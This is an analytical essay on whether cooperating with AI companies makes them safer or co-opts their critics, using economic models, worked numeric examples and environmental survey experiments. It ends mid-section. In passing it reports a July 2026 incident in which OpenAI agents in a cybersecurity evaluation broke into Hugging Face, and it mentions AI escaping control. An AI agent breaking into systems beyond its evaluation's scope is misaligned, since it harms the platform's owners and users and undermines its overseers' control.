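# Does Engaging with AI Companies Make Them Safer? The Case for Gradual Influence and the Risk of Co-optation

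## The strategy, the objection and how to test them

Engagement with AI companies is the strategy of cooperating voluntarily with the firms that develop advanced AI to get them to behave more safely. The people who pursue it fear that future systems could help someone start a pandemic or could escape human control. Some write safety policies for companies to adopt. Others test the companies' models, fund the companies, sit on their boards or work for them.

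Critics think companies gain more from engagement than the people trying to influence them do. They warn of co-optation, in which a company absorbs its critics' effort or credibility while changing little of what they object to. Supporters and critics of engagement also draw on the same small pool of people and money, so working to improve a company's policy leaves less time to push for a law.

### The companies and organisations

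- Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, makes the Claude models and presents safety as its central purpose.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit laboratory.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also train large models.
- METR and Apollo Research are outside evaluators: they test companies' models or review their safety claims without being part of the companies.
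- The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government, with technical staff from leading laboratories.
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded AI safety work since the mid-2010s.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice and has recommended jobs at AI companies.
- ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for binding limits. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, and PauseAI organises protests.

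### What engagement consists of

The standard example of designing a policy is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which contains conditional commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". METR set out the general idea, and Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. Other companies later published similar documents, and these policies are collectively called frontier safety frameworks.

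METR tests models for dangerous abilities when companies give it access. Open Philanthropy combined funding with board membership in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Some early investors in Anthropic also provided funding, because they believed its promises about safety. People can also join a company's staff, as Karnofsky did at Anthropic in 2025. An outside researcher who shows a company the weakness in a planned safeguard is advising it, with or without a contract.

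The strategy is meant to work through an "incentive gradient", a small difference in cost or reward that makes the safer of two options more attractive to a company. For example, a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons might add 5 per cent to the cost of running it. A company in a close race may refuse to install it. If researchers bring the cost down to 1 per cent, or if large customers start asking for the filter, the same company may install it without having changed its goals. Supporters hope that many steps of this size will add up.

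Public pressure can influence the same calculation without the company's consent. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. Binding law removes the choice for every company at once, so complying doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

### The case for gradual influence

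Karnofsky gave a long version of the case in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He concedes that he sees no route to a really low level of risk without government policy, because only common rules would get companies out of the race. He still defends working on companies because they are much easier to influence. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, advocates it funded asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and the pledges came quickly. In a legislature, by contrast, every interested party fights over every line. Karnofsky thinks the egg campaign worked because the standard was cheap for the companies and still did the hens some good. The advocates also had to settle for making things better, even if the result still wasn't good.

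The analogy fits engagement imperfectly, because Karnofsky gives much of the credit to public pressure, in the form of ten protesters at a company's door. The work of finding a standard that companies can adopt without much burden carries over to AI more easily. Karnofsky expects that work to be a larger share of the job in AI, which is one of his reasons for being inside a company. There he can try an idea, find the many ways it breaks, and fix it until the burden is small.

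An older argument, from Leung (2019) in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, is that companies should lead because they see what is coming before anyone else does. Leung held that states were badly placed to lead because technology outruns legislation, governments lack technical staff and AI companies operate across borders. Leung thought profit would be enough to motivate companies if bad conduct brought clumsy regulation or drove away customers and employees. Leung also said that companies could not do the job alone, since they cannot pass laws and are poor judges of their own compliance. The point about technical staff is now weaker, because governments have since hired technical experts.

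Governments may also fail to pass strong laws or to keep them. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, and Transformer noted that by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. An election does not remove a safeguard that a company has already built, although new management can.

Supporters of engagement expect safety improvements at one company to spread to others. If a company makes a safeguard cheap to use, its rivals have less reason to refuse it. Engineers who care about safety choose employers partly on that basis, so a good reputation for safety helps a company hire, and its rivals have to compete for that reputation too. A company with its own advanced models can also publish what it learns about their behaviour, which helps regulators even if no competitor changes anything.

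Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the objection that the most reckless of the leading companies may decide the outcome, however careful the others are. Karnofsky agrees that this would be true if safety practices didn't spread between companies. But he argues that if the strongest companies took even moderate precautions, their AI systems would control most of the world's resources and could help detect and stop dangerous ones. His argument depends on the careless companies being behind the careful ones, and on defence being roughly as easy as attack, which is least certain for biological weapons.

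Another worry is that safety-minded people speed up the race by joining it. Karnofsky answers that most competitors don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted and progress would slow only slightly. He acknowledges that he is an interested party, because his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder and the family has a very large financial stake in the company. He asks people to weigh the argument rather than trust him.

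### The objection

The objection combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The legitimation objection is that a company's practices come to look adequate because respected outsiders associate with it. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, applied this to the Open Philanthropy grant. Hoffman reasoned that if the money was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most likely endorsement as a safety project. This inference depends on whether $30 million was a meaningful sum to OpenAI in 2017. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to career advice. It argues that organisations such as 80,000 Hours signal approval by recommending jobs at AI companies and praising their leaders, when an honest warning could have alerted a whole community.

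Engagement could weaken pressure for regulation in more than one way. Voluntary action can persuade legislators that companies are already dealing with the problem, which makes a binding law less likely. This is usually called forestalling regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies deploy apparently protective technologies in ways that also shape the terms of oversight, and that this favours voluntary standards under industry control. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) contends that the profit motive increasingly makes companies' internal safety policies ineffective, which would make any reassurance they offer false. Even if a law passes, industry may bend the rules towards private benefit. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines this problem, known as regulatory capture.

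Pressure can also weaken because the people who would apply it are busy with other things. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that company safety teams, evaluation groups and shares in Anthropic give worried people something respectable to do instead of telling lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar argument, reporting that the senior policymakers its author meets typically do not yet know that serious people see a large problem.

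The claim of dependence is that people who need a company's goodwill stop criticising it. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, makes this claim in *What just happened?* (2026), partly from his own experience. He admits that he once voted down a post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also looked for public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, from Christiano's years there, and found none. Ngo grants that employees rarely attack their employer in public, but holds leaders of a movement to a higher standard. Contracts can also discourage criticism. In an open letter that Ferreras quotes, current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

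One of these claims can be true when another is false. An evaluator might lend a company credibility and still publish harsh results, and an employee might fall silent without lending it any credibility.

Some people see value in both working with companies and campaigning from outside. Karnofsky hopes that the campaigners for strict international regulation succeed. He regards modest company measures as prototypes for later rules, and thinks that public alarm makes companies more willing to adopt such measures. Transformer points to the British campaign against slavery, which combined efforts to persuade lawmakers with growing popular support. Much of the current disagreement is about side effects and where additional people and money should go.

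### Four tests

Additionality is the part of a safety improvement that would not have happened without the engagement. Though he favors engagement, Karnofsky says that when safety staff leave, a company tends to move other employees into safety work, so a new recruit may partly fill a place that the company would have filled anyway.

A practice is durable if a company keeps it even when doing so hurts its business. A company may keep an easy promise out of convenience, so the informative cases are those where a safeguard would delay a product or lose a customer. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is one such case.

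A practice can spread to competitors or into law, which matters because of Wiblin's point about the most reckless company. Leung gives the example of companies that make DNA to order, which screened their customers voluntarily some years before screening became US policy.

The last test is how much pressure is lost through engagement, which requires estimating what the same effort would have achieved as advocacy. Alfour reports that in little more than a year ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112 for its campaign. A commenter counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 and doubted that a signature meant much. Engagement that displaces such work loses a great deal of pressure if Alfour is right, but little if the commenter is.

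The tests conflict, because cheaper measures spread more easily but are also more likely to be ones that companies would have adopted on their own.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to observe

Measuring additionality or lost pressure requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without METR or the 2017 grant. Even insiders struggle to make this comparison. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that clear proof of counterfactual influence is hard to get on any board.

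Comparing companies does not solve the problem, because there are only a handful of them and they choose whom to let in. If the companies with the most outside partners also behave best, the partners may have improved them, or careful companies may be more willing to have partners. Many of the decisions that would settle the question are also confidential. Ngo adds in *What just happened?* that people can imagine so many alternative histories that anyone with a salary or a reputation at stake can pick a flattering one. Critics of engagement face the same temptation, since they can imagine that a strong law would have passed if companies had promised nothing.

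Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they fail in different places.

| Evidence | What it can contribute | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Conditions under which voluntary action changes companies' choices or makes a law less likely | The results depend on the assumptions |
| Survey experiments | A true comparison group, because chance decides who reads about voluntary action | Answers to a survey are a long way from votes in a legislature |
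| Audits of promises | Whether companies did what they said they would | A kept promise may describe what the company would have done anyway |
| The history of one policy | Durability under rising costs, and spread to competitors | It is a single case |
| Evaluators' records | What access testers had, and what changed after their findings | Companies grant the access, and testers want to keep it |
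| Insiders' accounts | Private reasons for decisions | Loyalty, grievance and confidentiality agreements distort them |
| Legislative history | Whether lawmakers copied a voluntary practice or cited it as a reason to wait | Bills that nobody introduced leave no trace |
| Other industries | Longer histories with known outcomes | Few industries have changed as fast as AI |

Predictions made in advance would help more than any of these. Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions like this should name the beliefs behind them, then admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Someone who joins a company to make it safer could write down beforehand what the company would have to do for the plan to count as a failure.

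## Models of how voluntary action changes company incentives and the chance of a law

Many of the models relevant to engagement come from economists who study why firms improve their conduct when no law requires it. These models usually start with a firm that weighs the cost of acting against the benefits. They show what must be true for the supporters or the critics of engagement to be right, though they can't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do next year.

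### One company's choice

In the simplest version, a company adopts a safety practice when

reputation gained + expected liability avoided > cost of the practice.

Reputation here means whatever the company gains from customers, recruits or investors by looking safer. Expected liability is the damages or fines a harm would bring, multiplied by the chance that the company would have to pay them. The cost covers computing, staff time and sales lost through delay.

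In an invented example, a company spends $1 billion a year on running its models, and the filter against biological weapons adds 5 per cent, or $50 million. If the filter brings in $15 million of extra business and avoids $10 million in expected damages, the company leaves it out. Once researchers cut the extra cost to 1 per cent, or $10 million, the company installs it.

| Form of engagement | What it changes in the company's choice |
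|---|---|
| Designing a policy | Lowers the cost by finding a standard that is cheap to meet |
| Testing models | Saves the company some of the cost of building tests; good results add to its reputation, and bad ones damage it if the tester publishes them |
| Funding | Pays part of the cost |
| Sitting on the board | Can make directors give more weight to harms that never appear in the accounts |
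| Taking a job | Lowers the cost through engineering, and gives the company staff who might leave if it behaves badly |

The model also shows that engagement changes a company's decision only when the company is close enough to adopting a practice for a modest change to tip it. If the filter brought in $60 million of business, the company would install it at either price, and the researchers who made it cheaper would only have saved the company money. If reputation and liability together came to $5 million, the company would refuse even the cheap filter.

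People disagree about how much reputation is worth. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the safety movement had one real commercial lever, the bet that users, regulators and investors would reward a focus on safety, and that safety has "lost the market". *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) also doubts that investors care about safety, reasoning that if they did, they would fund more safety research and press for stronger rules. That inference is weak, because an investor who values safety can instead buy shares in a company that pays for it. But if the sceptics are right, engagement has to work mainly by lowering costs.

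The liability term is capped because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $500 billion, the most it can lose is a twentieth of the harm. Relative to the damage, its financial reasons for caution are therefore weakest for the disasters that motivate most people who engage with AI companies.

### Competition between companies

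A company's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, described a collective action problem in which every company might prefer that all of them take precautions, but each rushes for fear that another will reach the market first. The longer paper behind it, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), concluded that existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be weaker than ideal and that competition may make the problem worse.

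OpenAI listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another to reciprocate, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, they all suffer if nobody is, a careful company loses little when a rival cuts corners, and the rival gains little by doing so.

An invented two-company game illustrates how these conditions interact. A careful company earns 10 if its rival is also careful but loses 8 if the rival rushes. A company that rushes earns 7 if its rival is careful and loses 2 if the rival also rushes. Being careful is the better choice only if the company thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above two thirds. If researchers make the safeguard 3 units cheaper, a careful company earns 13 against a careful rival and loses 5 against one that rushes, so that threshold falls to one third.

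Trust wouldn't be enough if rushing past a careful rival earned 14 instead of 7. Even with the cheaper safeguard, a company would then do better by rushing, whatever it expected its rival to do. Something would have to make rushing less profitable. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a law required electronics manufacturers to stop using lead solder in products sold in the European Union, so those that switched had little to fear from any manufacturer that didn't.

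Engagement can still help where trust matters. OpenAI recommended joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny, and public praise or criticism of companies according to how well they keep to safety standards. An outside evaluator who confirms that one company ran its tests gives the others a reason to run theirs, a benefit that the single-company model leaves out. OpenAI had an interest in the subject as one of the competitors. It shared Leung's doubts about whether conventional regulation could keep up with AI, but it also expected legal and political mechanisms to play an important role.

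Safety research can also put the companies that use it at a competitive disadvantage. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that without a law, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, and the safeguards slow them down. Reckless companies then build better models, attract more investment and use those models to develop the next ones. The essay therefore ranks strong research with weak policy below weak research with weak policy. As an example of how caution already hurts companies, it cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products.

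The essay treats the premise that caution slows a company down as perhaps its weakest. For example, businesses worried about data leaks might prefer a safer supplier, and a reckless company might suffer a failure that sets it back further than any safety check would have. The adoption condition narrows the argument further, because a safeguard that earns back its cost doesn't hold its adopter back. Only safeguards that a company adopts at a loss put it at a disadvantage, and for those the essay's case for a law that binds every company is strong.

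### The threat of a law

A company may also act voluntarily because it expects a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can campaign for regulation, but only at a cost to themselves. Firms can deter them by voluntarily cutting pollution until a law would add too little to justify that cost. This resembles standard models of competition, in which an established firm deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding, except that here the firm deters campaigning by treating consumers better.

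Suppose a law would be worth 50 units to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20, leaving a net gain of 30. If the firm voluntarily provides 31 units, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. The consumers therefore don't campaign, and they end up with one unit more than if they had. The firm has prevented the law, and nobody is worse off as long as the voluntary action costs the firm less than the law would have.

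This is a better result for voluntary action than its critics would expect, but it depends on consumers knowing how much the practice is worth to them. If they believe it is worth 31 units when it is really worth 5, they still don't campaign, and they end up 25 units worse off than if they had. The legitimation objection is about this kind of mistake. A respected evaluator makes the favourable result more likely by correcting the public's estimate, but less likely if the evaluator's name inflates it.

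Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Higher membership led firms to release less. The measure is indirect, because members of conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours who can put pressure on a firm without any law. The finding supports the idea that firms respond to organised concern, but it does not show how many laws their response prevented.

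In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how a firm, an activist and a regulator interact. They use "private politics" to mean activists' pressure on firms and the self-regulation that follows from it. In the model, the firm can adopt permanent self-regulation at any time, the regulator can impose a rule, and the activist can start a costly boycott and later call it off. They explain the model in plain language in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (LSE USAPP, 2018).

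A firm's reason for regulating itself depends on whether the regulator is active. Without an active regulator, the firm would carry on as before if activists left it alone, so it regulates itself to avoid or end a boycott. Private politics then benefits activists and harms the firm. With an active regulator, the firm expects a public rule and can regulate itself to avoid that more expensive outcome. Egorov and Harstad find that private politics in this case benefits the firm and harms activists. They also find that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay, perhaps because a regulator who thinks the firm may act on its own has a reason to wait.

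The reversal matters for AI because companies operate in many countries at once. The same frontier safety framework could be a concession in a country where no law is likely and a way to avoid a law in a country where legislators are drafting one.

The model assumes that self-regulation is permanent, but AI companies can revise their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A company can therefore forestall a law more easily than in the model, by making a promise while legislators are paying attention and weakening it afterwards.

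Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts to work best in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40 per cent at one point, even though governments had supported the plan. Campaigners against Nestlé's marketing of infant formula had little success for over a decade, until regulators in many countries stepped in. A few companies lead the AI industry, as in a concentrated industry, but individual users can easily switch chatbots.

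Companies can also influence how good the law is. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, socially responsible employees value the chance to correct a social harm at work, and the firm captures part of that value. In some settings, the firm profits most by lobbying for bad rules and then acting responsibly under them. Whether society gains or loses depends on how much it costs to capture the political process. By the same reasoning, if weak laws make safety work at AI companies feel more important, and so make safety-minded people easier to recruit, those companies have one more reason to want weak laws.

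### A worked example

Suppose a law would provide 80 units of safety and cost the firm 100, while a voluntary practice would provide 15 units and cost 10. If the law passes, it replaces the practice.

If the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing without the practice, expected safety is half of 80, or 40 units, and the firm's expected cost is half of 100, or 50 units. If the practice reassures legislators and cuts the chance to 20 per cent, expected safety falls to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 15 = 28 units, and the firm's expected cost falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 units. The public loses 12 units of safety and the firm saves 22 units of cost.

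If the law has only a 10 per cent chance of passing and the practice cuts that to 4 per cent, expected safety rises from 8 to 17.6. But the firm's expected cost also rises, from 10 to 13.6, so the firm will adopt the practice only if it cares about something besides cost.

| Chance of the law without the practice | Chance with it | Expected safety | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | falls from 40 to 28 | falls from 50 to 28 |
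| 50% | 42% | rises from 40 to 42.3 | falls from 50 to 47.8 |
| 15% | 2% | rises from 12 to 16.3 | falls from 15 to 11.8 |
| 10% | 4% | rises from 8 to 17.6 | rises from 10 to 13.6 |

If the law starts with a 50 per cent chance of passing, expected safety breaks even when the practice lowers that chance to about 38 per cent, and the firm breaks even at about 44 per cent. Between those two points, the practice benefits both the public and the firm. If the law starts with less than about a 19 per cent chance, the practice improves expected safety even if it removes that chance entirely, because 15 units for certain are worth more than so small a chance of 80. Two people who agree about everything a company does can therefore still disagree about engagement if only one of them thinks a strong law is likely.

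Engagement is most useful in the last row of the table. There, the firm would adopt the practice if its cost fell from 10 to below 6.25, or if it earned the firm a little under 4 units of reputation. Outsiders could help by designing a cheaper standard or by giving approval that customers value. In the first row, the firm saves 22 units by adopting the practice and will do so without help, so outsiders can't take credit for the practice itself.

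Outsiders might still change the quality of the practice. In the first row, the practice would have to provide 30 units of safety instead of 15 to make up for the lost chance of a law. But a better practice may also be more reassuring. Suppose outsiders raise its value from 15 to 20 units, and their involvement cuts the chance of the law from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Expected safety falls from 28 to 26, even though the practice has improved.

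The result also depends on how long the practice lasts and how strong the law would be. If the firm drops the practice as soon as the law has failed, expected safety in the first row is only 16 units. If the law would provide 25 units instead of 80, the practice raises expected safety from 12.5 units to 17, even though it still cuts the chance of a law from 50 to 20 per cent.

A voluntary practice could also make a law more likely, as Karnofsky hopes when he calls company measures prototypes. If the practice raised the chance of a law from 50 to 60 per cent, expected safety would rise from 40 to 54. But the firm's expected cost would rise from 50 to 64, so a firm that foresaw this and cared only about cost would refuse to adopt the practice. A company that knowingly builds a prototype for regulation must want something else, such as a safer world or a rule that also binds its rivals.

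### Moderate and radical activists

*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models two ways activists can influence firms. A confrontational activist threatens a firm with a campaign that would harm it, while a cooperative activist offers expertise or legitimacy. In the model, the greater the threat, the harder firms compete to work with the cooperative activist, who therefore has a reason to contribute to the confrontational activist's campaign.

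If Baron's model carries over to AI, protests by PauseAI make companies more willing to work with METR. In the model, a cooperative activist can offer a firm legitimacy, among other things, and the firm provides a social benefit in return. On this view, lending a company some credibility is an ordinary part of the bargain, and the legitimation objection should be about activists getting too little in return, as when an evaluator gives its approval for only a small change in practice.

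In Baron's model, when firms would reject the confrontational activist's demands, the cooperative activist chooses a socially responsible firm and the confrontational one campaigns against a firm that only maximises profit. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between AI companies, since outside partners may choose the ones that already behave well.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) combined a similar model with an online experiment. Firms offered more to work with the cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do more harm. A firm that already regulated itself offered less than a profit-maximising firm, because both activists favoured it and the confrontational activist threatened it with a milder campaign. Donors moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, and moved more when the goal was what the two activists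 achieved together.

The results suggest that a funder who believes in engagement might do well to pay for some protest too. They also suggest that if activists go easy on a company because it seems more responsible than its rivals, as Anthropic might, the company can offer less for their cooperation. People in an online experiment have no careers or friendships at stake, so the study can't show whether years of cooperation would make activists reluctant to criticise.

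Threats have limits too. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* models activists who choose target firms by how vulnerable the firms are. Firms have to decide whether to regulate themselves before they know whether activists will target them. Some firms are too hard for activists to move, and these firms just maximise profit. Private pressure may therefore fail with the company that matters most, the most reckless one, which Wiblin worries about.

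A radical campaign can also backfire by discrediting moderates who share its cause. Sociologists call the influence of radicals on moderates, whether it helps or hurts them, the radical flank effect. *The Radical Flank Revisited* notes that researchers have studied this effect mostly in campaigns aimed at elected officials and rarely in campaigns aimed at firms. So although Baron's models make it plausible that METR gains from PauseAI's protests, there is little direct evidence that it does.

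### Substitution and warning signs

All of this assumes that outside work adds to what companies would do anyway. An argument against that assumption, made in September 2026, is that companies pay for safety because accidents damage their brand and lead to lawsuits and regulation. They increase this spending until another dollar of it earns no more than another dollar spent on making their models more capable. If outsiders do some of the same safety work for free, the companies have less reason to pay for it.

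For example, suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safety, and a charity pays for $10 million of the same work. The company cuts its own spending to $90 million, total safety work stays the same, and the company has $10 million more to spend on the race.

The argument is strongest for work that makes today's products more reliable, because customers already pay for that. It is weaker for research whose results any company can use, because no company wants to pay for results its rivals get free. Companies will tend to do too little of that research. They also can't easily replace independent checks, since a company can't supply an outside opinion of itself.

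Safety work can also lead a company to take more risk, an effect called risk compensation. The standard example is a 1975 finding that drivers offset the added safety of their cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this effect from crowding out, in which outside work replaces the company's own safety work.

In its basic model, outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and an AI company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718, so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company gets a benefit of C + k, where k measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. As C increases, the benefit grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The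 company chooses the C at which these rates are equal, which is C = S − k.

Let k be 1. When the outsiders' safety work, S, is 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is about 61 per cent. If the outsiders double S to 4, the company chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to about 47 per cent. When k is 0, the chance is about 37 per cent however much safety work the outsiders do.

These results depend on the company holding back out of caution. A commenter objected that AI companies don't seem to be holding back much at present. The author agreed that this was probably right, but expected it to change if systems became both more useful and more dangerous. If the company is instead limited by what it can build, say to C = 1, doubling the safety work raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 per cent. The same research could therefore be clearly good now but become partly self-defeating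 if companies start holding back out of caution.

According to the September 2026 argument, companies and governments put more effort into safety when people see AI systems misbehave. These warning signs then become rarer, people relax, and the effort falls again. The main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The argument is that this incident made companies much more willing to pay for safety and security. Outsiders who help prevent visible failures could therefore remove the events that would otherwise have led to stricter rules.

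The author of the argument qualifies it heavily:

- Safety staff inside companies can still be valuable, because people who care about catastrophe are less likely to hide problems in order to score well on a test.
- Some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interest requires.
- The thermostat works slowly and unevenly, and governments may do too little or too much.
- Skipping safety work could cause small early failures that lead companies to prevent the larger ones, so removing warning signs may do only slight harm.
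- Once systems could take over if nobody restrained them, strong safeguards become essential.
- The argument hardly applies to ambitious research for future systems, or to ways of verifying a treaty.

The author mainly recommends spending more on political advocacy, but acknowledges that technology companies would probably respond by spending more on lobbying.

One reply is that preventing harm is good in itself. In the worked example, suppose an accident would raise the chance of the 80-unit law by 5 percentage points. Preventing the accident then lowers the expected safety from the law by 4 units, but it also avoids the harm from the accident, which could easily be greater. Anyone who chooses not to help prevent the accident has to be confident that it will be small, that people will notice it and that lawmakers will respond well.

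*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* calls it callous to hope for disasters and argues that a disaster becomes a warning only if people already understand what it would mean. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of COVID-19, which caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths but did not lead to an adequate effort to prevent the next pandemic. It adds that after a crisis, governments often adopt policies that are ready and look easy. This supports the author's call for advocacy, since someone has to prepare the policies, but it weakens the idea that more warning signs would be enough.

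The warning-sign argument also applies much more to some kinds of engagement than to others. A safeguard that quietly stops failures may remove a warning, but an evaluator who finds the same failure in a test and publishes it provides a warning without the accident. In the discussion of *Notes on risk compensation*, the commenter made the related point that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one over-optimistic company will press ahead alone. Confidential testing does much less to build that agreement.

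A similar dispute concerns safety teams inside companies. Some critics think these teams improve a company's appearance of safety more than its actual safety, so fewer people try to restrict it. In a reply to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, the career advisers the essay criticises disagreed that such work is harmful overall. They added that a job at an AI company, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some of their readers. Resolving the dispute with these models would require estimates of how much safer each team makes its company and how much safer it makes the company look.

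### Numbers that the models need

The most important unknown is how much a voluntary practice changes the chance of a law. In the worked example, the answer reverses depending on whether that chance falls from 50 to 20 per cent or only to 42 per cent, and nobody can observe the change directly. Survey experiments such as *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* measure people's support for regulation, which is one influence on that chance.

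The starting chance of a law is just as uncertain, and an election or an accident can raise it from low to high within months, while a company's policy may take a year to write. A practice that outsiders helped design when a law seemed unlikely could become an obstacle once legislators are ready to act.

The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits. Real companies have founders, investors and engineers who want different things, and some of them may accept a cost that the adoption condition would rule out. This matters most when a law is unlikely and the practice is unprofitable. One determined executive could then do as much for adoption as the whole reputation term, but the company might drop the practice after that executive leaves.

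## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens support for regulation

In the models, a voluntary practice makes a law less likely by reassuring people who would otherwise demand one. Survey experiments can test whether it reassures them. Researchers tell some randomly chosen participants that companies have acted voluntarily, ask all participants whether the government should pass a law, and compare the two groups' answers. Most of these experiments so far have been about the environment.

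### Six environmental issues

The experiments that bear most directly on engagement are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz. ("Preempt" here means forestall, not the overriding of state laws by US federal rules.) The researchers suspected that firms could use modest voluntary measures to head off much stricter laws. To test this, they surveyed voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often ask for environmental regulation.

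The activists came from two sources. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, invited a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers to take the survey, and 2,374 completed it in late 2013. Malhotra and his colleagues also co-sponsored an online petition urging Congress to act on climate change. They later emailed 10,710 of its signers, and 1,722 (16 per cent) clicked through. The other respondents were members of the US public and two samples of officials.

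For each issue, people first read one argument for a law and one against it, then said whether the government should pass the law. They then answered the same question again, supposing that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken some smaller step. In another scenario, only half the companies took the step and the rest did nothing. The step could be shallow or deep.

| Issue | Law that people considered | Shallow promise | Deep promise |
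|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales in the United States | No fishing in 20 per cent of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40 per cent |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon for all new cars by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified foods | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides | Ban | Free training for farmers in safe use | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
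| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30 per cent recycled content | 70 per cent recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 25 per cent fewer bird deaths | 60 per cent fewer bird deaths |

Some of the shallow promises added little to existing requirements. Federal rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so a promise of 40 for every car was close to what the law would have produced. The government also already required insecticide labels to include instructions for protecting bees, and Malhotra and colleagues judged that a promise of free training went only slightly further.

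Relatively modest programmes still made all three groups less willing to seek the stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and his co-authors had reported seeing the effect only when nearly all of an industry took part. Under the published wording, a promise from half of an industry might also reduce support for a law, though by less.

Supporters of engagement want good safety practices to spread to every company, but in these experiments, practices that covered the whole industry reduced demand for a law the most. A company that refuses to join may unintentionally benefit the public by giving people a reason to keep asking for a law.

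The model by Maxwell and colleagues shows that lower support for regulation isn't always a mistake. The shallow promises are worrying because they did so little about the problem. Giving up a 60-mile-per-gallon rule in return for a promise of 40 is a bad trade if 39 was coming anyway.

The choice of laws limits how far the result generalizes. Five of the six were bans, and all six went well beyond what companies had promised. A person could decide that a ban on neonicotinoids is excessive once farmers have had training, and still want a law that makes the training compulsory, but respondents couldn't choose that option. They also answered the same question several times with new information in between, which may have hinted that they should change their minds. Malhotra and his colleagues tested whether the earlier questions influenced the later answers.

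### A law that requires the same practice

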